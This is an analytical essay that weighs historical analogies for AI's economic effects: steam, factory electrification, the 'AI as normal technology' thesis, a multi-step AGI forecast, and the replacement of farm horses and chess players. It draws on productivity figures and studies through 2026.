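*AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*, a 2025 essay from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that AI continues a long development. Alan Turing stressed the potential of algorithms in the 1930s, the mathematics of neural networks dates from the 1940s, and machine learning dates from the 1950s. The essay attributes AI's recent usefulness to more data, faster processors and cheap cloud computing rather than a fundamental breakthrough. It doubts that AI will match electricity, and calls even matching the internet's effect between 1995 and 2020 "a very high bar". It argues that going online changed life for most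 consumers more than moving from Google searches to AI prompts.

The essay uses this history to argue against strict regulation, but the word "evolutionary" is too weak to support that argument. Steam engines also evolved, improving gradually for more than a century between Newcomen's pump and the high-pressure mill engine, and they still transformed transport. The comparison with Google searches was reasonable for a chatbot, but it leaves out AI agents that do a programmer's or researcher's work for hours at a time. The essay is more persuasive about AGI itself. It predicted no sharp boundary and no single moment when everyone would agree that AGI had arrived, and the arguments that followed OpenAI's Astra in September 2026 largely fit that prediction.

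### The growth rate did change

Defenders of Hassabis's comparison can accept everything Crafts found about steam, because Hassabis compared AI with the whole Industrial Revolution. British output grew by 0.6% a year between 1760 and 1780 and by 2.4% a year between 1831 and 1873. Part of the increase came from a faster-growing workforce, but growth in total factor productivity also rose, from zero to 0.75% a year. An economist in 1780 could have pointed out that no invention had ever produced sustained growth of even 1% a year in output per person, and would have argued for a 1% ceiling as confidently as The Gradient's essay argues for a 3% one.

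If "ten times bigger and ten times faster" refers to output, Crafts's figures also give a rough idea of the growth it implies. British output grew about sevenfold between 1760 and 1873. The table shows the yearly growth that different readings of the claim would require if the same change took 11 years instead of 113.

| Reading of the claim | Rise in output over 11 years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
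| Same size, ten times faster | sevenfold | about 19% |
| Ten times bigger, ten times faster | seventyfold | about 46% |

The world economy now grows by about 3% a year. The Decoder's headline describes ten industrial revolutions in a decade, which could even mean ten successive sevenfold rises in output, or a nearly 300-millionfold increase. Hassabis has not said that he means output, and he often talks about scientific discovery, so the "ten" is best understood as "very much larger" rather than as an estimate that anyone could test.

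If steam did so little at first, something else must have raised the growth rate. Crafts (2021) argues that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", which sped up technological progress over the long run rather than producing rapid growth in the short run. Kishtainy describes this as finding ways to turn scientific knowledge into useful products. AI might do something similar, since it can raise the productivity of research. Crafts, who did much to lower estimates of steam's importance, thought AI might be the basis for a fourth industrial revolution.

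AI's potential to change how inventions are made is a better reason for the comparison than any resemblance to the steam engine. There was good evidence of such a change by late 2026, when METR judged that AI was probably the main reason Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before. But that evidence comes from software research, where experiments run on computers. Britain's new method of invention also took decades to affect economic growth, so the British precedent alone supports a large effect better than a quick one.

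### Muscle and thought

Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, argue that steam is the wrong comparison because it amplified muscle, while AI amplifies thinking. They consider AI more like the invention of writing, which let people store knowledge outside their heads and build on it, but add that AI can also produce new knowledge. This is an interpretation, and the model supporting it assumes that AI multiplies a worker's mental capacity, so the model cannot show how large the multiplier is. Writing is also a poor precedent for rapid change, since most people in the world could not read until the 20th century.

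The difference between muscle and thought matters most for workers whom machines displace. Kishtainy summarises work by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who argue that new technologies displace workers from some tasks but also create tasks that people do better. Steam, electricity and computers led to jobs for engineers, telephone operators and software designers. Most of those new tasks required thinking. If AI can do the thinking as well, it may take over new tasks as soon as they appear, and technology would then create less new work for people, or none.

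AI might also spread faster than steam did because it can think. Crafts attributes steam's long delay to the time people needed to understand its potential when science was still primitive. Engineers had to develop better boilers, and physicists had to work out the theory of heat. AI can do some of that work in its own development and introduction. This may be why Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia on leave at Anthropic and one of the organisers of the July statement, expects that societies may have only a few years to adapt to AI, compared with decades for steam.

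Kishtainy doubts that the difference makes history useless as a guide. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's tests for whether AI is leading to unbounded growth, and most of their conditions were far from being met. Much of the economy is physical, and an AI that took it over completely would have to poach eggs, cut hair and soothe crying toddlers. Like other weak links, such tasks are a better argument against unlimited growth than against a very large change.

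Ben Garfinkel, who doubts that economic growth has accelerated steadily through history, connects the two comparisons in *The impact of artificial intelligence* (2023). He argues that general-purpose technologies usually transform economies very gradually, because many obstacles delay their effects. But if AI eventually replaces human labour in most kinds of work, he considers the closest precedents to be the arrival of farming and the Industrial Revolution. The comparison with these precedents assumes an AI that can do most human work, so it cannot be evidence that such an AI is near.

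## Electricity

People who expect AI to change the economy slowly usually cite electricity. Sundar Pichai used the comparison to stress AI's importance, but economists have studied electricity mainly because it took so long to raise productivity. American factories probably first ran machinery with electric motors in 1883, and their productivity did not jump until the 1920s. The comparison is about how quickly a working technology changes the economy, so it cannot show when AGI will arrive.

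### One motor in place of one steam engine

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The economic historian Paul David popularized the comparison with electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), replying that electricity had once been just as disappointing. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* reports that only 3% of homes had electric lighting at the turn of the century, about twenty years after the invention of the light bulb.

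Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains the delay by describing how factories worked. A steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. Friction in the shafting used up between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If a main shaft broke, work stopped in the whole room and sometimes the whole factory. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whether or not that suited the work.

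The first electric motors in factories simply replaced steam engines. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old system of shafts and belts. The mill could now use water power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor. In factories that needed a lot of power, a large steam engine was often still cheaper than a motor.

Fuel accounted for only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product, and later, better electrical systems typically used 20% to 25% less coal. Even at the top of both ranges, the saving was only 0.75% of total costs, so an owner with a working steam engine had little reason to replace it.

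### A motor for every machine

In the 1890s some factories began to divide their machinery into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors spread over about 40 workshops. Each workshop could run or stop independently, and a broken shaft stopped only one workshop.

The next step was to give each machine its own motor, which most engineers of the 1890s advised against except for the largest machines. Machines in a group rarely all needed full power at once, so a shared motor could be fairly small. Separate motors each had to handle their machine's maximum load, and together they often needed five to seven times the capacity of a shared one.

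The advantage of electric motors turned out to be in factory layout. Without shafts overhead, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, which shortened the distance materials travelled. They could put up lighter buildings, because the roof no longer carried heavy shafting, and use travelling cranes anywhere in the plant. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machines and number of workers. Those reports probably overstate the gain, since they came from firms that had chosen electricity, but the gain is many times larger than any saving on coal. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts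 and belts.

The table's 1919 share of power comes from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), and the other shares come from Devine. The growth rates are calculated from the productivity index that Devine reprints.

| Year | Share of factory machine power from electric motors | Growth in factory output per hour of work over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|
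| 1899 | under 5% | 1.4% a year |
| 1909 | 25% | 1.3% a year |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 1.1% a year |
| 1929 | about 78% | 5.6% a year |

Electric motors already supplied half of factories' power before productivity growth sped up. Until the 1920s, most of those motors drove groups of machines, often in buildings designed for steam power. Someone who judged electrification by the motors' share of power in 1919 would have thought it half finished, when most of the benefit was still to come.

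### Why the gains came in the 1920s

David and Wright call the electrification of factories a "long-delayed and far from automatic business", and they give two main reasons for the delay. Many old factories still worked, so replacing them was not profitable. Electricity also became much cheaper only after about 1914, when large regional power companies replaced factories' own generators. In the 1920s investment was high, and firms built new plants that they could design around individual motors. Total factor productivity in manufacturing had risen by less than 1% a year for three decades, but between 1919 and 1929 it rose by more than 5% a year. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a general cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

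But electricity was not the only general cause. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year moved to the United States. The First World War interrupted this immigration, and Congress then restricted it. After 1920 an hour of factory labour cost 50% to 70% more, relative to other prices, than it had ten years earlier. Employers became more careful about whom they hired and kept workers longer, which made them more productive. David and Wright treat this as a largely separate development that coincided with the last stage of electrification.

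The forty-year delay depended partly on the price of power, the age of the factories, a world war and a change in immigration law, so it does not measure how long people need to learn to use a new technology. The delay could have been different in another country or decade.

David held to his view of computers for years. *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) lists what a new general-purpose technology requires, including new equipment, skills, forms of organisation and regulations, and says that these typically take "decades, rather than years" to put in place. He thought enthusiasts suffered from "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness, because they saw the distant future clearly but not the obstacles just ahead. He also warned that the benefits were not guaranteed. American productivity growth did quicken in the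 late 1990s, about a quarter of a century after the first microprocessors, but the faster growth lasted only about a decade. The electrical analogy had given a useful forecast, unlike most historical analogies.

### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the same lesson to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They use the word to reject the idea that AI is something like a new species that may escape human control. The political scientist Yascha Mounk told Narayanan that anything on the scale of electricity still feels "pretty abnormal" (Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*). This is a fair complaint about the word, but it doesn't affect the argument.

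The argument divides the path from research to economic effect into stages. Narayanan describes four of them in O’Reilly, in *Is AI a "Normal Technology"?*:

1. *Invention*: researchers improve what AI models can do.
2. *Product development*: companies turn the models into something that people can rely on for a particular job.
3. *Diffusion*: early users find out where the products help and where they fail.
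4. *Adaptation*: whole industries, and sometimes laws, change to suit the new way of working. Narayanan expects this stage to take the longest.

Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster progress at the first stage doesn't speed up the others as much. Narayanan and Kapoor say their conclusion would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

They illustrate the gap between methods and products with games and driving. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars gathered better data, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. Ordinary businesses pose a milder version of the problem, because much of what employees know has never been written down and AI has to learn it separately in each organisation. Tests can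 hide the gap. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of law, not the judgement needed to prepare a case.

Safety concerns also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of software that predicts individual behavior, such as whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these programs relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting that a doctor suspected sepsis.

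The main evidence about how organisations adapt to a new technology comes from electricity. Factory owners had to change their buildings, hiring and supervision, and could learn how to do so only by trial and error. Narayanan and Kapoor add that electricity, computers and the internet each took several decades to spread, and they expect AI to take as long.

The safety cases are persuasive for medicine, policing and transport, but they are less relevant to programming or office work, where mistakes usually do less harm. There the forecast depends mostly on how slowly organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many readers find their thesis almost tautological, and they call it "a very weak claim". This is true of the claim that AI has to be put to use before it has effects, which hardly anyone disputes. But the stages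 do not imply how long the process will take. The estimate of decades comes from the historical cases, so it depends on how closely AI resembles them.

### Quick adoption and slower output

By some measures, AI has spread far faster than electricity did. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion weekly users. That month, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. Cheaper power was one reason American factories finally electrified, but the price of electricity never fell nearly that fast.

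Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that a company can make a product available to millions of people overnight without changing how they work. A survey from August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. By the survey's figures, this use raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour of work with AI produced about 25% more than an hour without it.

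Those shares of working time are small, but so was the share of factory power that motors supplied in 1899, which was less than 5% sixteen years after their first use. ChatGPT was less than two years old at the time of the survey. Comparing hours with horsepower is rough, but it suggests that AI started faster even by the stricter measure. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare AI with personal computers. Those reached 20% of American adults in three years, whereas generative AI reached 40% in two. But computers cost far more than chatbots, and their buyers may have used them for many more hours.

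Narayanan and Kapoor report that nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using such models on any given day. They also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically. The low figure is therefore weaker evidence for slow diffusion than it seems. The obstacle was apparently a menu that people ignored, and OpenAI could remove it with a software update. Power companies had no comparable way to remove the shafts from factory ceilings.

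The best evidence that output lags comes from programming, the work that AI has changed most. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The increase was much smaller at later stages. MIT Sloan reports that developers with AI tools started 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose moderately and total use did not rise.

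Demirer and his colleagues explain this by weak links, in this case the steps that still depend on people. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. The elasticity measures how easily one can take the place of the other, and it is 0 when neither can replace the other at all. The standard formula shows what such a low figure means. Suppose that AI's contribution, *a*, and people's contribution, *h*, both start at 1 and matter equally:

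output = (½ · a⁻³ + ½ · h⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI's contribution rises by 180%, to 2.8, and people do the same amount as before, output rises by 24%. Even if AI's contribution were infinite, output would rise by only 26%. The equal weights are just an illustration, but the result is close to the 30% rise in releases. Under this formula, output can grow much further only if people do more of their part or AI takes it over.

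Releases and downloads are imperfect measures of software's value. A release may contain more than it used to, and people have limited time for apps, so total use could stay flat even if the apps improved. An earlier study found similar results with weaker tools. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, used a program trained to recognise AI-written code to estimate that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States. But Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that this raised productivity by only 3.6% by the end of 2024, with all of the gain among experienced programmers. Beginners used AI more but gained almost nothing.

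Medicine shows that quick adoption and slow disruption can happen together. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, and its number of radiologists has grown by 55%, according to the British magazine Prospect. The hospital has found that AI does part of a radiologist's job, and it apparently still needs people for the rest.

### Whether AI can install itself

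Critics of the "normal technology" view object that electricity could not help with its own adoption. Engineers spent decades working out where the machines in a factory should stand. An AI agent can study how a company works, write the software that connects it to the company's records, and answer employees' questions about how to use it. Sarma and colleagues briefly made this argument, suggesting that a capable AI might help with its own introduction. If so, much of the trial and error that took decades with electricity could take months with AI.

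In 2025 AI needed people to fit it to a company's work. OpenAI, for example, was sending its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. AI agents have improved a lot since then, and the jump in coding activity shows that they can now do much of the programming involved. But releases have risen only slightly, which suggests that writing software was not the main thing holding companies back.

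Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many obstacles lie outside the technology. American air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century equipment, although its drawbacks are obvious. Better AI could design a replacement, but someone must still pay for it, approve it and retrain the controllers. AI can therefore speed up the work of adaptation, such as writing software or training material, but it can do much less about getting permission or agreement, at least while people make those decisions.

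New companies may avoid some of these delays. American factories gained most from electricity when firms built new plants instead of adding motors to old ones. A new company can organise itself around AI from its first day, and unlike a factory owner in 1920, it doesn't need a new building. Competition from such companies could replace old ways of working faster than existing companies can reform. Licensing rules would limit this in law and medicine but would hardly affect software or advertising. AI's effects will therefore probably arrive at very different times in different industries, as Narayanan and Kapoor also expect.

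*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) attacks the essay more broadly and suggests that people like it mainly because they want it to be true. It also argues that two of the essay's predictions have failed or soon will. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They made testable predictions so that others could judge whether AI was behaving like a normal technology, and a failure should count against them. But both predictions are about what AI can do, so their failure would weaken the essay's claim that people can easily stay in control of AI more than its forecast that the economy will change slowly.

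### AI research without outside adoption

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, regards AI's ability to improve itself as the central question. On this view, an AI company that uses its own models for research barely needs the later stages, because it is both developer and user, its staff are experts, and no regulator or customer has to agree. METR's finding that AI is probably speeding up Anthropic's research fits this argument. If AI keeps speeding up AI research, it could become far more capable in a few years while most hospitals and offices carried on much as before.

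Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI companies could speed up their own research, but they doubt that this would let AI remove the obstacles elsewhere. In their 2025 guide, they write that self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design cannot remove external limits on building and using powerful AI. At the time, they also thought the field was nowhere near self-improvement.

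Their position had shifted somewhat by November 2026. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a new research organisation, STABL, and say they expect AI to keep improving quickly. They also plan to test regularly for self-improvement. In the first tests, AI agents wrote research papers without close guidance, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks whose results are easy to check, where it has improved rapidly. This is compatible with METR's finding, which concerned well-specified tasks. The disagreement is about whether progress on checkable tasks is enough to keep the research loop going.

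Kapoor and colleagues still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They place themselves between those who believe superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and those who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. In drug development, for example, AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years, and people often end the discussion there. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask how much of the testing could be done faster, for instance by computer simulation, and how regulators would have to change.

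This makes their forecast harder to test, because it now depends partly on choices that governments and companies have yet to make. If regulators reformed drug trials and AI's benefits arrived in ten years, the slow forecast would be wrong, but the theory behind it could still be right. The theory would be harder to defend if AI transformed an industry whose institutions had hardly changed.

### A forecast of under 1%

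Forecasters can also estimate timing by listing the steps between a technology and its effects. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for an Open Philanthropy contest. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and that is in use on a large scale. They listed ten things that would have to happen by 2043, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities.

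| Step | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn skills faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| AI costs less than $25 an hour to do a person's work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production expand enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
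| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who both worked in AI, used history mainly to estimate how quickly things improve. They argued, for example, that robots still struggled with basic tasks after decades of effort, and that computer chips were unlikely to become more than about 100 times as efficient within 15 years. Their final probability is very low because they multiplied ten probabilities together. They conceded that this method is "almost fated to produce low odds", but considered it fair because every step was necessary.

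More than three years later, their estimates for software look too low. They wrote that nobody knew how to build the algorithms, and that AI might struggle to learn skills that people acquire through years of feedback. Since then, Anthropic's Claude and a mathematician have proved the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI's Astra has worked out unfamiliar games in about half as many moves as human players. These results don't show that AI can learn every job, but they make the 40% estimate for the learning step hard to defend.

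The cost estimate is probably out of date too. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations per second, at least ten thousand times Kurzweil's most cautious figure, and allowed for an error of a factor of 10,000 in either direction. Their forecast implies that chips will improve by about 36% a year. Epoch AI's estimate that costs fall 13-fold a year is not directly comparable, because it includes better software, but it suggests that the computing power needed for a given ability is falling much faster than chips improve. Nobody has yet shown that this trend will extend to all kinds of work.

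The other steps have changed less. AI is still much weaker at physical tasks than at software. Chip production has grown quickly but would need to grow far more for AI to do most of the world's work. None of the five possible derailments has happened, though seventeen years remain, and some people in the industry now want a deliberate slowdown.

Even if the first three steps are certain, multiplying the other seven gives only about 10%, though that is 25 times the original forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave AGI roughly a 20% chance by 2039, under a definition that leaves out most physical work, so part of the remaining difference comes from whether robots are required.

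The multiplication also treats the steps as more separate than they are. Very capable AI could help design robots and chips, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders only partly allow for this. A war that delayed AI by five years would push it past the forecast's deadline if the software were ready in 2040, but not if it were ready in 2030 and the robots and factories followed within a few years.

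## Horses and chess players

Some people who expect AI to cause sudden changes in work compare workers to horses. In *Horses*, a short essay from December 2025, Anthropic researcher Andy Jones writes that engines improved steadily for two centuries with little effect on horses, and that nearly all the horses then disappeared within a generation. Chess programs also improved steadily, yet within about ten years grandmasters went from nearly always beating them to nearly always losing. Jones thinks AI may overtake human workers in the same way.

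The comparison with horses and chess players is about how quickly AI could replace workers, and especially how much warning they will get. It cannot show when AGI will arrive, because a steady trend is not enough to determine how far away machines are from overtaking people.

Jones also cites his own job, where he and other long-serving staff used to answer about 4,000 technical questions a month from new colleagues. Late in 2024 Claude became good enough to answer some of them, and six months later Jones was getting about 80% fewer questions. He hopes people will get the two decades he thinks horses had, but expects them to get much less.

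The Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief had compared workers with horses long before. In a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints, he argued that computers would take over mental work as engines had taken over physical work. Human labour would become less important, as horses did when farmers bought tractors. He thought wage cuts could only delay this, just as smaller rations of oats could only have delayed the switch to tractors. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, and farmers still gave up their horses.

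### How fast the horses disappeared

Jones says engines improved by 20% a decade, which multiplies performance about 38 times over 200 years. Crafts's figures for the coal that steam engines burned imply about 15% a decade, so Jones's rate is a little high but reasonable. His dates are less reliable. He dates the steam engine to 1700 and says horses were unaffected for 120 years, which would be until 1820. But the number of horses and mules on American farms rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 21.5 million in 1900 and did not start to fall until about 1920.

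Jones also writes that 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. The US Department of Agriculture's farm counts, in its table *Horses and Mules*, show a slower decline.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Change since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 24.1 million | – |
| 1920 | 25.2 million | up 1.2 million |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | down 6.3 million |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | down 5.0 million |
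| 1950 | 7.6 million | down 6.3 million |
| 1959 | 3.0 million | down 4.7 million |

The population fell by 60% between 1930 and 1950. It took from 1920 to 1959 to fall by nearly 90%, about twice as long as Jones says. A separate government series, which Ag Proud quotes, shows a drop from 18.7 million animals in 1930 to 3.1 million in 1960, or 83% in thirty years.

The decline was also steady, with farms losing roughly half a million animals a year for four decades. The percentage fall grew only because fewer animals were left. The decline did not take people by surprise, either. The Census Bureau's *1930 Census of Agriculture* includes a study of why the number of work animals had been falling, written when three-quarters of them were still on farms.

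Jones could reply that counting animals understates the decline, because the work they did fell faster than their number. Csorba (1959), a government economist, reports from a survey in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* that about two-thirds of the farms that used work animals in 1956 did so on fewer than ten days that year. Many owners evidently kept a horse long after they had stopped depending on it. Working days would therefore show a steeper decline than the table does, though nobody seems to have counted them for the whole period.

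### The chess calculation

Chess players have Elo ratings, numbers whose difference predicts how many points each of two players will score against the other, with a win worth one point and a draw half a point. The formula is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A player who is 382 points ahead can expect to score 90%, and one who is 382 points behind can expect 10%. Going from 90% to 10% takes a change in d of about 763 points.

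Jones says that chess programs gained about 50 points a year. At that rate, a gain of 763 points takes 15 years. In ten years the grandmaster's expected score would fall from 90% to 34%, a clear but not overwhelming change. The steady trend is well supported. AI Impacts examined the ratings of the best programs from 1984 to 2018 and found no sudden jump equal to more than ten years of ordinary progress. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled about four years.

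Jones's figure of a decade should have been fifteen years, but the calculation supports the main point. The table shows how a grandmaster with a constant rating would do against programs that gain 50 points a year.

| Time | Grandmaster's expected score |
|---|---|
| 20 years before the program draws level | 99.7% |
| 10 years before | 95% |
| 5 years before | 81% |
| When the program draws level | 50% |
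| 5 years after | 19% |
| 10 years after | 5% |

The program's rating rises by the same amount every year. The grandmaster's score falls by 5 percentage points between twenty and ten years before the program draws level, and by 62 points from five years before that point to five years after. Someone watching only the results would have seen almost no change for a long time and then a collapse, which they could have forecast years ahead from the ratings.

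### One threshold or many

A machine's steady improvement looks sudden when people judge it by whether it beats a fixed standard, there is essentially one standard to beat, and whoever chooses between machine and human can switch quickly. Chess meets the first two conditions almost perfectly because it is one game with an obvious winner, but farm work had no single standard to beat.

Olmstead and Rhode's *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture* describes a long stage in which many farms used both horses and tractors, largely because early tractors could do only some of the work. The first petrol tractors were huge and could plough a field, but they could not pass between rows of growing corn without crushing it. The Farmall, which went on sale in 1924, was the first general-purpose tractor that could. Rubber tyres later made tractors better at hauling, which farmers had left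 to horses.

The 1956 survey shows how far each job had moved from animals to tractors. In 1940, most of this work still depended on horses and mules.

| Job | Share of the acreage still worked by horse-drawn machines, 1956 |
|---|---|
| Planting corn and cotton | 12% |
| Ploughing with an ordinary plough | 9% |
| Weeding between rows | 6% |
| Mowing hay | 5% |
| Sowing grain with a drill | 2% |

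The shift to tractors also varied from farm to farm. Horses worked mainly in the North and West and mules in the South, where small cotton and tobacco farms often could not afford a tractor. Horse numbers began to fall in 1915, but mule numbers kept rising until 1925. The United States had 246,000 farm tractors in 1920 and 4.69 million in 1954, according to Southeast AgNet (2026). Each purchase depended on a particular farm's size, crops and debts, so the smooth national decline was the sum of millions of separate decisions.

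The same thing happened on a smaller scale with steam. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester. By 1833, after the railway opened, there was one. Yet railways gradually created more work for horses in other jobs. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because trains carried far more people and goods than coaches had, and horses took them to and from the station.

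This is also the best interpretation of Jones's experience at Anthropic. Within months, Claude passed the standard for one of his tasks, answering new colleagues' questions, but he still had the rest of his job.

Even with many thresholds, change can be fast if the machines improve quickly. If the hardest job required a machine ten times as good as the easiest job did, engines that improved by 20% a decade would take about 126 years to get from one to the other. If AI's ability doubled every four months, as some estimates of METR's time horizon suggest, it would take about 13 months. Nobody has shown that the difficulty of real jobs can be measured on such a scale, but the example shows why the steady decline of horses is weak reassurance about AI.

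### Crashing waves and rising tides

In April 2026, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech published *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, which tests whether AI overtakes people suddenly or gradually. In a *crashing wave*, AI goes from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding within a short time. In a *rising tide*, it improves at short and long tasks together. The first version used more than 3,000 tasks and 17,000 evaluations by workers, according to MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy. A revision in July roughly doubled the number of tasks and more than tripled the number of evaluations.

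The researchers started with the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks that make up each occupation. They kept the text-based tasks on which a language model could plausibly save at least 10% of the time. For each task, they wrote up to two realistic examples and gave each example to five of 41 language models. People with experience of the job then rated every answer from 1 to 9, as a manager would. A 7 meant that the manager could use the answer without changes, an 8 that it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better.

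Across the models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Success fell slowly as tasks got longer. The table compares the slope that Mertens and colleagues found with the one they calculated from METR's data on software and research tasks, with both starting at 60%.

| Length of task | Success on MIT's slope | Success on METR's slope |
|---|---|---|
| Starting length | 60% | 60% |
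| 10 times as long | 53% | 34% |
| 100 times as long | 47% | 15% |

If AI's success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer, its progress comes in waves. If AI is good at one-hour tasks and hopeless at hundred-hour ones, longer tasks become feasible in quick succession as it improves. With METR's slope and a doubling time of four months, AI would go from 10% to 90% success on a given task in about four and a half years. With MIT's slope and measured pace, it would take about twelve years.

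Progress was fast. The best models succeeded at about 60% of tasks lasting an hour and a half in spring 2024 and more than 70% by autumn 2025. If that pace continued, they would succeed at 88% to 97% of the tasks by 2030. The paper's April version had projected 80% to 95% by 2029, according to ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026). Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound, because the growth in computing power behind recent progress may not last. They conclude that governments have several years to prepare.

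The study's design may explain part of the flat slope. Each question included all the information needed to answer it, and the models had to reply in no more than 700 words. Long tasks are often long because people have to find the right information, so the study may have removed some of the difficulty from the longest ones. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that they left out work that involves opening files, using software or talking with other people over time. MIT FutureTech noted in its announcement, *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026), that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. The gap between that result and the study's 60% suggests that success on self-contained questions is a poor guide to success on whole projects. However, the study's models date from 2025 or earlier, and those of late 2026 are much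 better at long tasks.

Even if AI improves gradually, like a rising tide, employers could switch to it abruptly. In the spring of 2024, the estimated success rate was 67% on tasks lasting a few minutes and 44% on tasks lasting several days. At the study's pace, the short tasks would reach 90% in mid-2028 and the long ones in early 2031. An employer who insisted on 90% before letting AI work unsupervised would see tasks of nearly every length qualify over a span of about three years. Farms took forty years to give up horses, and this switch could be much faster. The calculation ignores differences between individual tasks and the cost of fitting AI into each workplace, both of which would spread the dates out.

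### Whether workers are like horses

Most economists who reject the comparison say that people can change jobs and horses could not. The tractor is good evidence for this because it displaced both. Steckel and White report that the number of American farm workers fell from 13 million in 1910 to about 6 million a century later, while the country's population more than tripled. Most of the people who left found other work, but there was little for the horses.

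Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016) argue in *The race between machines and humans* that Leontief's prediction failed because technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines. They estimate that about half of American job growth between 1980 and 2007 came from the faster growth of occupations with many new job titles, such as computer support specialist. Automation also lowers wages, which makes it more profitable to invent new work for people, so the process tends to correct itself.

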